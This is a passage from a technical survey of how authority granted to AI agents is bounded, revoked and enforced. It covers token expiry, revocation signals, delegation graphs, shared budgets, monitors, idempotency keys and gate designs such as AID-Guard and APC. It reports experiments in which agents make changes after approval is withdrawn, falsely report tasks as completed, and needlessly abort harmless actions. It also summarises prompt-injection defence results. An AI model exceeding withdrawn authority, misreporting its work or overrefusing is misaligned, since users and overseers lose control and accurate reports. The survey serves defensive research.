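- The policy lists every fact that matters.
- The parties that supply statements are honest, never reuse an identifier, and attach each approval to the version for which somebody gave it.
- Nobody can forge a signature, and the clocks stay within ε of the true time.
- The service never forgets which reservations it has already accepted.

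Lean also checked twenty counterexamples, and several show how the guarantee fails without one of these assumptions. For instance, if the service applies a choice that CommitGate made before a revocation, the model allows an unauthorised effect. If a supplier reuses an identifier, the mixture of approvals 3 and 4 can pass.

The proofs are about the model, which doesn't cover crashes or policy changes, and nobody has proved that the Python services behave the same way. The prototypes with separate services also don't meet the honesty assumption as written, because they don't always take the ticket's version from the approval record. The tests set both versions to the same value, so the problem didn't arise, but a team building on the prototypes would have to fix it.

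Santos-Grueiro reports that another research group's reconstruction of his design made invalid commits in 44.5% of cases on a set of attacks created for CONTINUITY, while CONTINUITY itself made none. He objects that the reconstruction used a different policy and a different final service, and that the attacks test properties CTA doesn't claim to provide. Both objections are reasonable, but an independent test of the original code would be more convincing than either result.

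### Expiry and short-lived tokens

An expiry time is the simplest protection because it works without anyone sending a message. The release contract expires at 17:00. If the release service never received the release manager's 15:05 withdrawal, the agent could still publish for almost two hours. A shorter expiry reduces that time but may force the release manager to approve the same release again.

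With short-lived tokens, an approval can last all afternoon while each of the agent's tokens lasts five minutes. The issuer gives the agent a new token only if the approval is still valid, so revoking the approval takes effect at the next renewal. The drawback is that legitimate work also stops if the issuer is unavailable.

A five-minute token can allow many more unwanted actions than a ten-second reservation, and not only because it lasts longer. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest estimating the number of operations that can take place under outdated authority as

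v × (TTL + δ).

Here v is the number of operations per second, TTL is the token's lifetime in seconds, and δ is the delay in seconds before news of the revocation arrives. For an agent that makes two calls per second, with a 300-second token and a 10-second delay, the budget is 2 × (300 + 10) = 620 operations. Cutting the token's lifetime to 60 seconds reduces the budget to 140. A single-use reservation allows at most one operation, which the reservation specifies.

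Issuers can also revoke a token before it expires. OAuth has a standard request for this, but as Zhu and Wang explain, it invalidates only the named token. Work may still continue if a service has stored an earlier confirmation that the token was valid, the agent has used the token to obtain another one, or a queued job won't check the token again.

### Revocation signals

A system that detects a revocation can notify the others so that they don't have to wait for a token to expire. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines standard messages for this. It is mainly for companies whose employees sign in to many services through one identity provider. If the provider ends an employee's session, it can send each service a signed "session revoked" message that identifies the session and may include the time of revocation. Other messages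 report that a password has changed, a device no longer meets company rules, or a user's estimated risk has risen.

CAEP became a final standard in September 2025. Tulshibagwale (2025) writes in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!* that this took more than six years of work by tens of companies. The standard covers "robotic users", so a provider could use it to end an agent's session. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum requirements for products that exchange three CAEP messages, including "session revoked".

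One limit of CAEP for staged authorisation is that its messages are asynchronous, so the sender doesn't wait for every receiver to act before it continues. Under the *Shared Signals Framework* (Tulshibagwale et al., 2023), a sender can push messages to a receiver, or the receiver can poll for them. In the specification's example, the provider creates the message 168 seconds after it revoked the session. That number is only an illustration, but an agent could complete many steps in that time.

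CAEP is also limited in scope, because none of its eight message types withdraws approval for a single release. Ending the agent's session would stop the release, but it would also stop the agent from fixing the tax error. A company could instead put the approval in a token and withdraw it with the message that reports a change to a token's contents, but both sides would have to agree on what that content means.

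The methods compare as follows:

| Method | How long authority can survive revocation | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Check the approval within the write | No time at all | The same service stores the approval and makes the change |
| Reservation | Up to τ + 2ε, for one effect | Both services support reservations and keep similar time |
| Short-lived token | Until the token expires, for every call it allows | An issuer that is available for each renewal |
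| Pushed signal | Until the message arrives and the receiver acts on it | A working connection and a receiver that understands the message |
| Ordinary expiry | Until the expiry time | A clock |

An organisation can combine several of these methods. A signal can update the release service's record within seconds, the service can check that record just before publishing, and a short expiry can limit the damage if the signal is lost.

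### Revoking one link in a chain of agents

Revocation becomes harder when agents delegate to other agents. Suppose a developer authorises a bug-fix agent, A, and a monitoring agent, B. Both ask another agent, C, to read the status of production, and C asks a hosting company's agent, D, to read the logs. If the developer's company withdraws A's delegation to C, should C and D stop?

VERA answers this by treating the delegations as a graph. Let reach(G) be the set of agents that can trace their authority back to the developer through the graph G. When somebody withdraws the delegation e, the agents that lose their authority are

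T = reach(G) \ reach(G without e).

The backslash means "except those in". Before the withdrawal, A, B, C and D all have authority. Afterwards, C can still trace its authority through B, and D can trace its own through C, so T is empty. If B had never delegated to C, T would contain C and D.

One common shortcut is to revoke C and everything below it, but this would interrupt the work that B legitimately requested. Another is to revoke only the agents within one company's own systems, but this could leave D running at the hosting company after D had lost all its authority.

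Liu and colleagues replayed 1,960 withdrawals on delegation graphs recorded from 25 test set-ups in LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. Revoking everything below the withdrawn link was correct in 35.7% of cases. Revoking within one company was correct in 49.0%, and missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed a company boundary. VERA was correct every time because the test used VERA's own definition of the right answer, so the informative result is how often the two simpler methods differed from it. The researchers designed the workflows, so the percentages don't measure how often these errors would happen in ordinary use.

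When a company withdraws several delegations at once, its software needs to calculate their combined effect. If the company withdraws A's and B's delegations to C together, C and D should both stop. But withdrawing either delegation alone stops neither agent, so software that calculates the two results separately and combines them will leave both running. In randomly generated graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent that should have stopped in about 21% of the batches tested. A company is most likely to withdraw many delegations at once after a security incident, when leaving an agent running is especially harmful.

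The calculation took at most about two milliseconds for 2,000 agents, and checking the signed evidence took just under half a second. A service does this when it receives notice of a revocation, not before every tool call. VERA doesn't deliver that notice, so it still needs signals or short-lived tokens.

The formula also assumes that one valid path is enough. If the policy requires both A and B to authorise C, withdrawing either should stop C, but the formula would keep it running. The software also has to treat each permission separately. If A let C restart production and B only let it read the status, C must lose the permission to restart when A's delegation ends.

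### Work that continues after the agent stops

When authority for one task is withdrawn, a shared worker should stop work on that task, even if it should keep running for others. Zhu and Wang describe a case in which a user successfully cancels an agent's task, revokes its token and sees its process exit. But the agent had already queued a message, and a shared worker that is still authorised to work for somebody else picks it up and makes the change anyway.

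Their protocol withdraws the authority in four stages:

1. A central record ends the old authorisation, so nobody can issue new permissions from it. The same operation fixes a list of every service that its work could reach.
2. Each service on the list installs a *fence*, after which it refuses any effect that depends on the old authorisation. It reports the effects it accepted before the fence.
3. The services account for every message that passed between them. Otherwise, each could truthfully report an empty queue while a message was on its way from one to the other.
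4. A verifier combines the reports and returns "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate".

"Quiescent" means the old authorisation can no longer cause any new effect at the listed services. The shared worker can continue a task only if another current authorisation independently covers that exact task. The system must record the switch rather than relabel A's work as B's.

In a small scripted test without real outside services, the late effect went through in both runs that relied on cancellation alone and in a run that ended the authorisation centrally but installed no fences. It did not go through in either run that used fences, in one run after a restart, or in another with an outdated process. All 17 test cases gave the outcome the researchers had specified in advance. These results show why the fences are necessary, but not how the protocol would perform with a dozen commercial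 services that fail in different ways.

The protocol never treats a timeout as success. If a service doesn't reply, or offers no way to inspect or block its pending work, the result remains "indeterminate", however long the user waits. An organisation that wants to be able to stop an agent's work therefore has to find out what a service can cancel and report before letting the agent use it.

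## Limits across several steps, retries and unknown outcomes

An agent can have a valid grant for every step it takes and still produce a result that nobody allowed. Suppose a user authorises the purchase of one item, and the agent passes the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. As Zhou and Zhang point out, both agents can stay within their own limits while the user ends up with two items.

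To prevent this, the software can keep one record of the limit for the whole task and reserve part of it before each purchase. It allows a purchase only if

used + reserved + requested ≤ limit.

| Event | Separate limits | Shared reservation |
|---|---|---|
| A asks to buy one item | Allowed, because A has bought none | 0 + 0 + 1 ≤ 1, so the software reserves the item for A |
| B asks to buy one item | Allowed, because B has bought none | 0 + 1 + 1 > 1, so the software refuses |
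| Both agents finish | The user has two items | The user has one item |

The software must check the limit and make the reservation in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, both agents could find the item available, as with the two transfers that overspent Peng and Wu's team budget. If A's purchase definitely fails, the software can release the reservation and let B buy the item. If A's request times out, the item may already be on its way, so the reservation has to stay until somebody finds out whether the purchase went through.

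### Budgets for a group of agents

The same problem can cost much more when agents spend money. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) describes a company with fifty procurement agents, each allowed to place supplier orders of up to $50,000. The company can tolerate $250,000 of exposure in a day. If an alert about rising prices makes every agent place one order at its limit, the orders total $2.5 million, ten times what the company can tolerate. The paper proposes a shared ledger. Before each order goes out, software charges the ledger according to the loss the order could leave behind.

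Trusted software has to set these charges, because a compromised tool could describe a risky order as harmless. It could also split a large order into several that each fall below the limit. Binding each approval to one exact order doesn't prevent splitting, because every small order can have its own valid approval. A ledger that adds up the orders can detect it, but the total may still understate the danger, because fifty orders that rely on the same mistaken alert can all go wrong together.

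In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for delegating authority between agents, one agent can give another a token with a budget of 50 cents. That budget is a ceiling for the token, but the service that checks the token doesn't record how much the agent has already spent, so other software has to track spending.

Another approach is to divide the budget when an agent delegates. In *Concordat* (2026), a toolkit for building agents, an agent with $100 that gives $30 to a helper has $70 left, so the two can't spend the same money. An early version accepted negative amounts, so giving a helper −$30 would have raised the first agent's budget to $130. The developers fixed this in the next version.

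Dividing a budget lets each agent work without consulting the others, but one agent may hold money it doesn't need while another runs out. A single item can't be divided. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that two agents can hold the same narrow permission when only one may use the last unit. Narrowing their tokens further doesn't decide which one gets it, so they need a shared record or an exclusive assignment.

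### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Some forbidden results have nothing to do with quantities. An agent may have permission to read confidential documents and permission to send external e-mail, but the user doesn't want it to send the documents out. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a system called the Agentic Principal Chain (APC), which keeps a history of the session and checks each new action against it. APC describes an agent's authority as

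S = (R, A, D, X).

R contains the resources the agent may use, A the types of action it may perform, D the classes of data it may handle, and X the combinations of actions it may not perform in the same session. When one agent delegates to another, the software combines the first agent's authority with the limits of the second agent's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The helper gets only the permissions that appear in both sets, but it inherits every prohibition from either, so it can't get around the ban on reading and then sending by passing the second half of the job to another helper. APC also carries budgets along the chain, including a limit on the number of irreversible effects, and whatever the parent has already used counts against the helper's budget.

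Muruaga tested APC by assuming that the model was already following an attacker's instructions. The test software let the agent make one legitimate tool call and then inserted the attacker's call itself. On AgentDojo, APC cut the success rate of data-stealing attacks to zero, from between 75% and 100% depending on the domain. It also blocked all 544 data-stealing cases in another benchmark, InjecAgent. A separate check on whether actions fit the declared task reduced destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and attacks that manipulated data or settings from 90.5% to 12.1%. The drawback was that agents completed fewer legitimate tasks, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other.

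Muruaga proves that the software never admits a forbidden combination, provided that X lists all of them and the software admits actions one at a time. Without the second condition, one helper could ask to read while another asks to send, and both requests could pass because neither action is in the history yet. The history also covers only one session, and Muruaga assumes that an attacker can't work across sessions. Without that assumption, an agent could save a confidential document in an ordinary file on Monday and send it on Tuesday, when the new session's history wouldn't show that it had read the document. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, GAAP, that records disclosures across tasks.

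A ban on a combination of actions can block harmless ones. If an agent reads the payroll and then invites a supplier to lunch, the ban blocks the invitation even if it contains no payroll data. Rules on *value flows* depend on where the content of a call came from, so they could allow the invitation while blocking an e-mail that contains salaries. For example, ToolFence checks the sources of sensitive arguments, and VIGIL checks both the order of events and the flow of values between calls.

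Tracing values gets difficult once a model has read the payroll, because anything the model writes afterwards might depend on that data. CaMeL addresses this by separating task planning from data processing and using an interpreter to record which values each result depends on. These systems can enforce only the relationships they detect, so a script that reads and sends a file in one call may look like a single harmless step.

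### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives a general account of the rules that software can enforce by watching a program and stopping it before a forbidden step. A gate with a session history is this kind of monitor. One of Schneider's examples forbids sending messages after reading a file, which needs only two states:

| Current state | The program reads a file | The program sends a message |
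|---|---|---|
| No file read | Allow, and change the state to "file read" | Allow |
| File read | Allow | Stop the program |

Schneider proves that a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*, rules that some particular bad thing never happens. If Γ is the set of acceptable runs, a safety property has to satisfy

σ ∉ Γ ⇒ ∃i ∀τ : σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ.

Here σ is a run of the program, σ[..i] is its first i steps, and τ is any way the run might continue. The formula means that every unacceptable run has a point after which no continuation can make it acceptable, and the monitor has to act before that point.

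A limit on total payments is a safety property. Suppose an agent may pay out at most $100 in total and proposes payments of $60, $30 and $20. The third would bring the total to $110, and no later step could change the fact that the agent had exceeded the limit. The monitor can therefore add up the payments and stop the third. A limit on purchases, a required order of events and a forbidden combination work the same way.

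A monitor can't enforce a rule that something must eventually happen. In another of Schneider's examples, a customer pays for a service. The monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else until it has provided the service, but the seller can still do nothing. A monitor also can't guarantee that a program meets a deadline, because it can stop the program but can't stop time from passing. The release contract requires production to pass its health checks within ten minutes. The gate can't ensure this, so the contract has to specify what happens if the checks fail.

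Information flow falls outside the class for a different reason. Whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only one run. It can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending anything after reading a file, but that rule also blocks harmless messages like the lunch invitation. Some flow-tracking systems analyse the program itself, which can provide information that isn't available from watching it run.

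Even a perfectly enforceable rule depends on its definitions. Schneider notes that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them hard to find, and a rule about sending works only if its definition of "send" includes them all. For an agent with a terminal, the definition would have to cover many ways of sending.

### Checking the route to an action

A history of actions may not include the reasons for them. An agent might propose a $200 payment to a supplier because the user asked for it, or because a document it read contained an instruction to pay. The tool, recipient and amount are the same in both cases, but the user authorised only the first payment.

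*Same Action, Different Justification*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests whether defences can tell such cases apart. Its benchmark consists of matched pairs that end in the same irreversible action, such as a payment, a deployment or a database change, but only one half of each pair has an authorised route to it. The pairs fall into five families, which differ, for instance, in whether the user's words show what the user wanted, whether a delegated agent stayed within its scope, and whether software can verify the chain of decisions leading back to the user.

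The study compared five defences. Keyword filters separated none of the pairs, as expected, since the two actions in each pair are identical. A language model that saw the user's input and the proposed action separated the pairs in the two families where the input revealed the intention, but scored 0% on the other three. When it couldn't verify the chain, it mostly erred by allowing the action. Three stronger models also failed on chain verification, so using a stronger model doesn't seem to solve the problem if it lacks the necessary information.

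The proposed defence, Causal-Chain Authorization (CCA), receives a trusted record of where the request came from, what scope each agent had, and whether the log covers the whole route. It also checks whether the action fits the user's intention. CCA separated all five families and took a median of 0.1 milliseconds per decision.

This comparison is better evidence for the value of the record than for CCA's way of using it, because the language-model judges didn't have the record. A judge with the same information might have done much better. The result also depends on software that keeps the record reliably, which *Same Action, Different Justification* assumes. CCA can't tell whether the content is correct, so a properly authorised chain can still contain a false invoice. It also can't reason about conditional evidence, which it would need to do for an instruction such as "pay if the goods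 have arrived".

### When a payment times out

An agent authorised to make one payment may still make two if its first request times out and it retries. The payment service may never have received the request, may have made the payment and lost the reply, or may still be processing it, and the agent can't tell which. In Schneider's terms, "pay at most once" is a safety property, but "pay at least once" isn't. A gate can guarantee at most one payment by blocking every retry, but then the supplier may never get paid.

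Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how agents handle this. His benchmark, LIMBO, has six simulated services, including billing, e-mail and deployment, and twelve kinds of fault. Software counts the effects that actually occurred, so the results don't depend on what the agents report. Across 25,930 runs with nine models, the outcome depended heavily on the fault. For the six strongest models in the main comparison, the results were:

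| What happened to the request | Runs with a duplicate effect |
|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| The service carried it out, but returned an error | 8% |
| It was still in progress and took effect 90 seconds later | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

The strongest models usually check whether the first request worked before they try again. This prevents a duplicate if the request succeeded and only the reply was lost, but it can fail if the request is still in progress. Suppose a payment request times out. The agent checks the account 30 seconds later, finds no payment and sends the request again. The original request then goes through at 90 seconds, and the supplier receives two payments.

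Li proves that no strategy based only on checking can avoid this. Any strategy that always completes the payment within time T when the original request has disappeared must send a second request by T. If the original is merely slow, and arrives after T plus the delay before payments show up in the account, the agent sees exactly the same things up to T, so it sends the second request in this case too.

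Waiting helps only if the service has a known maximum delay. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, agents that waited up to an hour before checking took an average of 50 simulated minutes, and in 84% of runs they produced the right effects exactly once.

### Stable identifiers

The usual solution is an *idempotency key*, an identifier that stays the same across attempts at the same operation. For example, if a request to the payment company Stripe repeats an earlier key, Stripe returns the result of the original charge instead of making another. The agent can therefore retry without knowing what happened to the first attempt. Stripe rejects a request that reuses a key with a different amount.

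In LIMBO, adding keys to every operation that needed one reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 28% to 4%. Agents used the keys in 98% of runs without special instruction. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key for a slow request caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or invented a new one for the retry.

The software around the agent should therefore assign the key and attach it to every attempt, just as it should supply the version number for a version guard. This is harder with an agent than with an ordinary program, because an agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan. Zhou and Zhang's examples are altering the arguments, splitting the request and switching to another tool. If the agent replaces one $200 payment with two of $100, neither request looks like a repeat of the original. The key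 has to belong to the authorised operation, such as "pay invoice 318", and the limit has to cover every way of carrying it out.

Automatic retries can cause more errors when a service doesn't support keys. Many client programs resend a request after a timeout without the agent's knowledge. In Li's tests, these retries reduced the share of runs with exactly the right effects from 72% to 50%.

An agent that can't check the result may do better than one that can. Duplicates occurred in 13% of runs when the agent had no way to look up an operation's result, compared with 28% to 31% when it had one. The rate was lower without a lookup because the strongest models usually asked the simulated human operator instead. That operator could always see what had happened, but a real operator often can't. Asking is still sensible, because agents are poor at noticing these errors. In 90% of the runs with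 a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

### AID-Guard's three checkpoints

A key prevents a service from repeating the same request, but it doesn't show whether the first request had valid authority or whether the limit still has room for it. Tong, Dai and Guo (2026), in *AID-Guard*, combine these checks. Their system requires every request to pass three checkpoints, called H1, H2 and H3. For the purchase of one item, they would work like this:

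| Checkpoint | What the software does | Status of the item |
|---|---|---|
| H1, observation | Rebuilds the facts about the request from trusted records, and ties this assessment to one transaction | Available |
| H2, issue | Rechecks those facts, uses up the user's confirmation if the policy requires one, reserves one unit of the quota and issues a single-use capability | Reserved |
| H3, claim | Rechecks everything at the component that holds the shop's credential, and marks the capability as claimed | In progress |

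A *capability* is a signed token that lets one holder make one exact request. The agent never gets the shop's credential, so it can't skip H3. If agent B reaches H2 after agent A has reserved the item, the quota is used up and B gets no capability. Just before the purchase, AID-Guard compares the request with the approved one and has the shop check any condition that could have changed.

If the purchase succeeds, AID-Guard counts the unit as used. If the reply gets lost, the unit stays reserved, and AID-Guard doesn't issue a replacement until the outcome is known. The shop must confirm that there was no purchase and block any late delivery of the request, since the original request may still arrive even if the account shows no purchase. AID-Guard can then either release the unit or transfer it to one new request, but not both.

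This works only if the shop can recognise the original request by a stable identifier, close it permanently, report reliably whether it succeeded, and keep a record of the outcome for as long as recovery might take. If the shop can't do this, the unit stays reserved until an authorised person can establish the outcome.

Tong and colleagues tested the payment side in Stripe's test mode, where no money moves. All 210 trials, which included repeated, changed and duplicate requests, ended as they had specified in advance. In another 30 trials, they sent requests to confirm and cancel a payment at the same time and checked that no payment had gone through. The cancellation took effect first every time, so these trials don't show what happens when the confirmation does. Other tests did cover payments that succeeded but whose reply was lost.

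In another test, an attacker had complete control of the agent's proposals in AgentDojo. AID-Guard blocked all 44 attacks and allowed all 44 matching legitimate actions. This result assumes a correct list of approved calls, because the researchers took the list from the benchmark's own answers.

With the strict list, the DeepSeek agent completed 20 of 48 harmless tasks, compared with 41 without protection, and the Qwen agent completed 25, compared with 42. Most of the additional failures occurred because the agent used an approved tool with slightly different arguments. When the researchers allowed a range of arguments and up to three uses, completions in a new run rose from 12 to 22 for DeepSeek and from 17 to 26 for Qwen, still with no successful attacks. The prototype also increased the median time per operation from 2.9 to 6.8 seconds. AID-Guard is good evidence that one approval can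 stay tied to one effect through a failure, but its strict form would be hard to use in practice.

### Permission to retry

A user's authority can change after a step times out and before it is retried. Marla and Bhatnagar (2026), in *Permission to Retry*, give the example of a refund that goes through but whose reply is lost. Before another worker resumes the task, the user loses permission to issue refunds. The worker should no longer send a refund, but it may still need to find out whether the first one succeeded. Permission to issue a refund is separate from permission to check its status, and withdrawing the first shouldn't remove the second.

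Marla and Bhatnagar compared four ways of resuming after an interruption. They ran each on LangGraph and on Temporal, a system for long-running workflows, with 14 sequences of events and three kinds of refund service. One kind recognises repeated keys, another lets the worker look up results, and the last does neither. This gives 2 × 14 × 3 × 4 = 336 runs, with 42 for each policy on each system. Both systems produced the same results:

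| What the worker does | Runs handled correctly | Refunds correctly completed | Correctly left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the refund again with a new key | 30 of 42 | 15 | 0 |
| Checks the authority, then sends again with a new key | 36 of 42 | 15 | 6 |
| Sends again with the original key | 31 of 42 | 16 | 0 |
| Looks up the first refund and never sends another | 42 of 42 | 21 | 6 |

The totals in the second column include 15 refunds that each policy correctly refused. The first policy reported 27 successes, but 12 of them involved a second refund. Checking the authority prevented refunds after the user had lost permission but still allowed six duplicates. The original key prevented duplicates only where the service recognised it, and it did not prevent refunds after the user had lost permission.

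The last policy scored perfectly, but in the sequences that Marla and Bhatnagar describe, no refund request is lost on its way to the service. If one were lost, a worker that never resends would leave the customer without a refund. They also wrote the policies, simulated services and checking software themselves, and used no language model. The study clearly shows why authority, keys and records of results serve different purposes, but it can't show how often each policy would fail in practice.

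The order in which the software saved its records affected whether it could recover from an interruption. If the worker had already stored the service's confirmation, it could finish the task without contacting the service again, even when the service offered no way to look anything up. If the reply never arrived and the service offered no lookup, the outcome remained unknown.

An action whose outcome is unknown should still count against the limit. If an agent may refund £100 in total and a £60 refund times out, the agent has £40 left until somebody finds out whether the refund went through. The system also has to keep the record of that refund if the grant is revoked, because revoking the grant doesn't settle the outcome. An organisation needs somebody to resolve these cases, or they will gradually use up the limit.

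### Compensation and its limits

When a duplicate has already happened, the remaining option is *compensation*, a further action that offsets the duplicate, such as refunding an extra charge. Database researchers developed this idea for *sagas*, long transactions made up of smaller steps, each with an action that can undo it. For example, if an agent books a flight and then can't find a hotel, it cancels the flight.

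Compensation rarely restores the original situation completely. A refund returns the money, but the customer may have gone overdrawn in the meantime. Li's benchmark therefore still counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate. Once confidential information has been disclosed to a recipient, no later action can undo the disclosure.

The compensating action can also go wrong. An agent that sees two identical charges may refund both, or refund the original and leave the customer's order unpaid. If it refunds a payment whose outcome is unknown, it may return money it never took. A refund therefore needs its own authority, a stable key and a reference to the exact charge it reverses. The approver can grant that authority in advance, as the release manager did for restoring version 2.4.1, but the agent should confirm that the charge went through before issuing the refund.

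## How agents behave when authority is missing or withdrawn

Gates, keys and reservations would matter less if capable models reliably followed the rules they were told. Researchers have tested this either by stating the rule and then withdrawing the agent's authority while it works, or by giving the agent an ordinary request and seeing whether it works out the limits itself.

### Authority that changes during a task

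Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks, each ending in a lasting change on a local service. The instructions allowed that change only while the approval, and the conditions under which somebody had given it, still held. Once the agent had started preparing the change, the test software withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. What the agent could learn about this varied:

- In the *silent* runs, it received no signal.
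- In the *notice* runs, the result of its preparation came with a factual notice of what had changed.
- In the *status* runs, it received no notice but had a tool throughout the task for looking up the current position.

Each model went through 36 runs of each type, with no gate to stop it. The table counts the runs in which the agent finished the task by making a change it no longer had authority to make:

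| Model | Silent | Notice | Status tool | Used the tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |

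The results in the silent column are less bad than they look, because in 22 of the 36 silent runs the agent's tools could not have revealed the change, so it had no way to know that it should stop. In the other 14, reading the data again would have revealed the change. GPT-5.6 Sol still finished without authority in 8 of those 14, Sonnet in 9, Qwen in 11 and Gemma in 13. Fable did so in 6 of the 11 that it answered.

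GPT-5.6 Sol found an authorised way to finish in 11 of its 36 notice runs, for example, and Sonnet in 8, so the good results after a notice don't come from agents simply giving up.

### Why a notice worked better than a tool

After a notice, the model only has to apply the rule to a fact it has been given. With a status tool, it must also decide to check, and do so after the change has happened. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always did. Sonnet never broke the rule after a notice, but with the tool it checked in only a third of its runs, and its unauthorised completions fell only from 30 to 22.

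The harness should therefore look up the status itself and put the answer in the prompt, as it should with version numbers and idempotency keys. A notice can still come too late. In 12 of the 15 cases where Qwen failed despite a notice, it had sent the final write together with the preparation, before the notice could reach it.

To exclude such cases, Santos-Grueiro compared pairs of silent and notice runs in which the model had behaved identically up to the change and the notice arrived before any write. In these pairs, unauthorised completions fell to zero with the notice for GPT-5.6 Sol (from 17 of 20), Sonnet (from 29 of 34) and Fable (from 15 of 19). Gemma still ignored the notice in 8 of 32 pairs and Qwen in 3 of 22.

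The samples are small, and each combination of task, change and signal ran only once. The 95% interval for Sonnet's rate of unauthorised completion is 68% to 92% in the silent runs and 45% to 75% with the status tool. These intervals overlap, so it isn't clear how much the tool helped Sonnet. GPT-5.6 Sol's interval fell from 53–82% to 2–18%, an improvement that is much harder to attribute to chance.

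Fable's counts are also limited by refusals. Anthropic's service refused to answer in 107 of Fable's 288 runs, under a cybersecurity category that also catches harmless security work. It refused every run of three tasks and none of six others, so the remaining runs aren't a representative sample. Refusals were about as common when authority stayed valid (26 of 72 runs) as when it changed (81 of 216), which suggests that withdrawing authority didn't cause them.

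Models can also be too cautious. In a separate test with 54 synthetic tasks, each model was told whether the environment had flagged its authority as invalid, then had to commit or abort without further checks. GPT-5.6 Sol committed only 4 of 215 flagged actions, but it also aborted all 54 harmless ones, saying it needed to revalidate first. Sonnet committed none of the flagged actions and 22 of the 54 harmless ones. Qwen committed nearly everything, including 207 of the flagged actions. An agent that cannot confirm its authority may therefore protect the user mainly by declining to act, even when the action is harmless.

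### Full marks for unauthorised changes

Ordinary benchmarks can miss this kind of failure completely. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks (changing an address, returning an order and cancelling an order) from τ-bench, the predecessor of the τ²-bench used to test ACG. He kept the official scorer and added an approval that the account's owner could withdraw.

In one condition, approval was withdrawn immediately before the agent's first change to the database. Gemma, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet made the unauthorised change in all 12 of their runs. The scorer gave every run full credit because it compares only the final database with the expected one. In another condition, the agent learned of the withdrawal when it looked up the approval's status. The same four models then left the account unchanged in all 12 runs, as the rule required, and the scorer counted none of those runs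 as a success.

The models could not have noticed the late withdrawal, so the first result is evidence about the scorer, not the models' obedience. But a developer who chose between agents by this score alone would pick one that ignores withdrawn approvals over one that respects them.

The same situation can arise in normal use with LangChain, which doesn't recheck approvals when a tool runs. In 23 runs, Santos-Grueiro changed something while writes were waiting for a person's decision, and all 28 pending writes went through without authority. No instruction to the model could have prevented this, because LangChain gives the model no turn during that wait.

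An agent can invalidate its own approval. All five models at some point sent two writes in one message, both approved for version 7 of a ticket. The first write created version 8, so the approval no longer covered the second write, but LangChain applied it anyway in all five cases.

### Publishing a bug fix after losing approval

The OpenHands experiment with bugs in the Requests library is closer to the developer's release. The agents' instructions named a status command and told them to publish to staging, which had its own grant, if they lost approval for production. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet produced these results, with 12 runs in each row:

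| Approval for production | What the release service checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed valid | The code version and the approval | 12 published to production |
| Withdrawn silently | The code version only | 12 published to production without authority |
| Withdrawn silently | The code version and the approval | 11 published to staging, 1 stopped |
| Withdrawn visibly | The code version and the approval | 12 published to staging |

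After a silent withdrawal, none of these agents used the status command before first trying to publish. The code passed its tests every time, including in the 12 unauthorised releases, so the tests gave no sign that anything was wrong.

The third row is encouraging because the refused agents did not look for another way into production. But they were following a fallback written for them, and agents recovered less reliably when they had to find their own. In the service tasks, a gate checked authority at the moment of commit and refused the change. In 42 of those runs per model, the agent could have regained its authority, for instance by renewing an outdated condition. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 30 runs and Sonnet in 16. Naming a permitted alternative in advance is therefore worthwhile.

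The OpenHands test used only two bug-fixing tasks, each run twice per model and condition. It also provides almost no evidence about Qwen and Gemma, which published anything in only 2 of their 32 runs. In 22 of the other 30, they reached the run limit, so they may have avoided unauthorised releases only because the runs ended before they reached that step.

### Working out the limits of an ordinary request

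In these experiments, the instructions stated the rule. People usually just ask for something and expect the agent to understand what they haven't asked for. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested how well agents do this. They collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions, from news reports, online forums, legal and policy documents, and research papers. They described each case with an authorisation contract

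𝒜 = (I, 𝒞, 𝒪).

In the contract, I is the user's instruction, 𝒞 is the set of results that count as completing the task, and 𝒪 is the set of actions that the user did not authorise. In one example, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent posts a reply from the user's account that contains sensitive code, then reports the correct fix. It has satisfied 𝒞 but also performed an action in 𝒪. The agent sees only the instruction, while the researchers used the full contract to build the task, brief a simulated user and judge the run. Unlike a step contract, this contract is not enforced by a gate.

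Language models turned the 44 cases into working tasks, and then produced 242 variations by changing the setting, the harm at stake or the pressure on the agent. A person approved the plan for each variation. All 286 tasks can be completed without exceeding the user's authority, but nothing blocks the unauthorised action. Each task applies one of fourteen pressures:

| Source | Pressures |
|---|---|
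| The user's instructions or settings | A vague scope; a phrase with two plausible meanings; an expired instruction that still seems to apply; goals that conflict; a standing setting that contradicts the current request |
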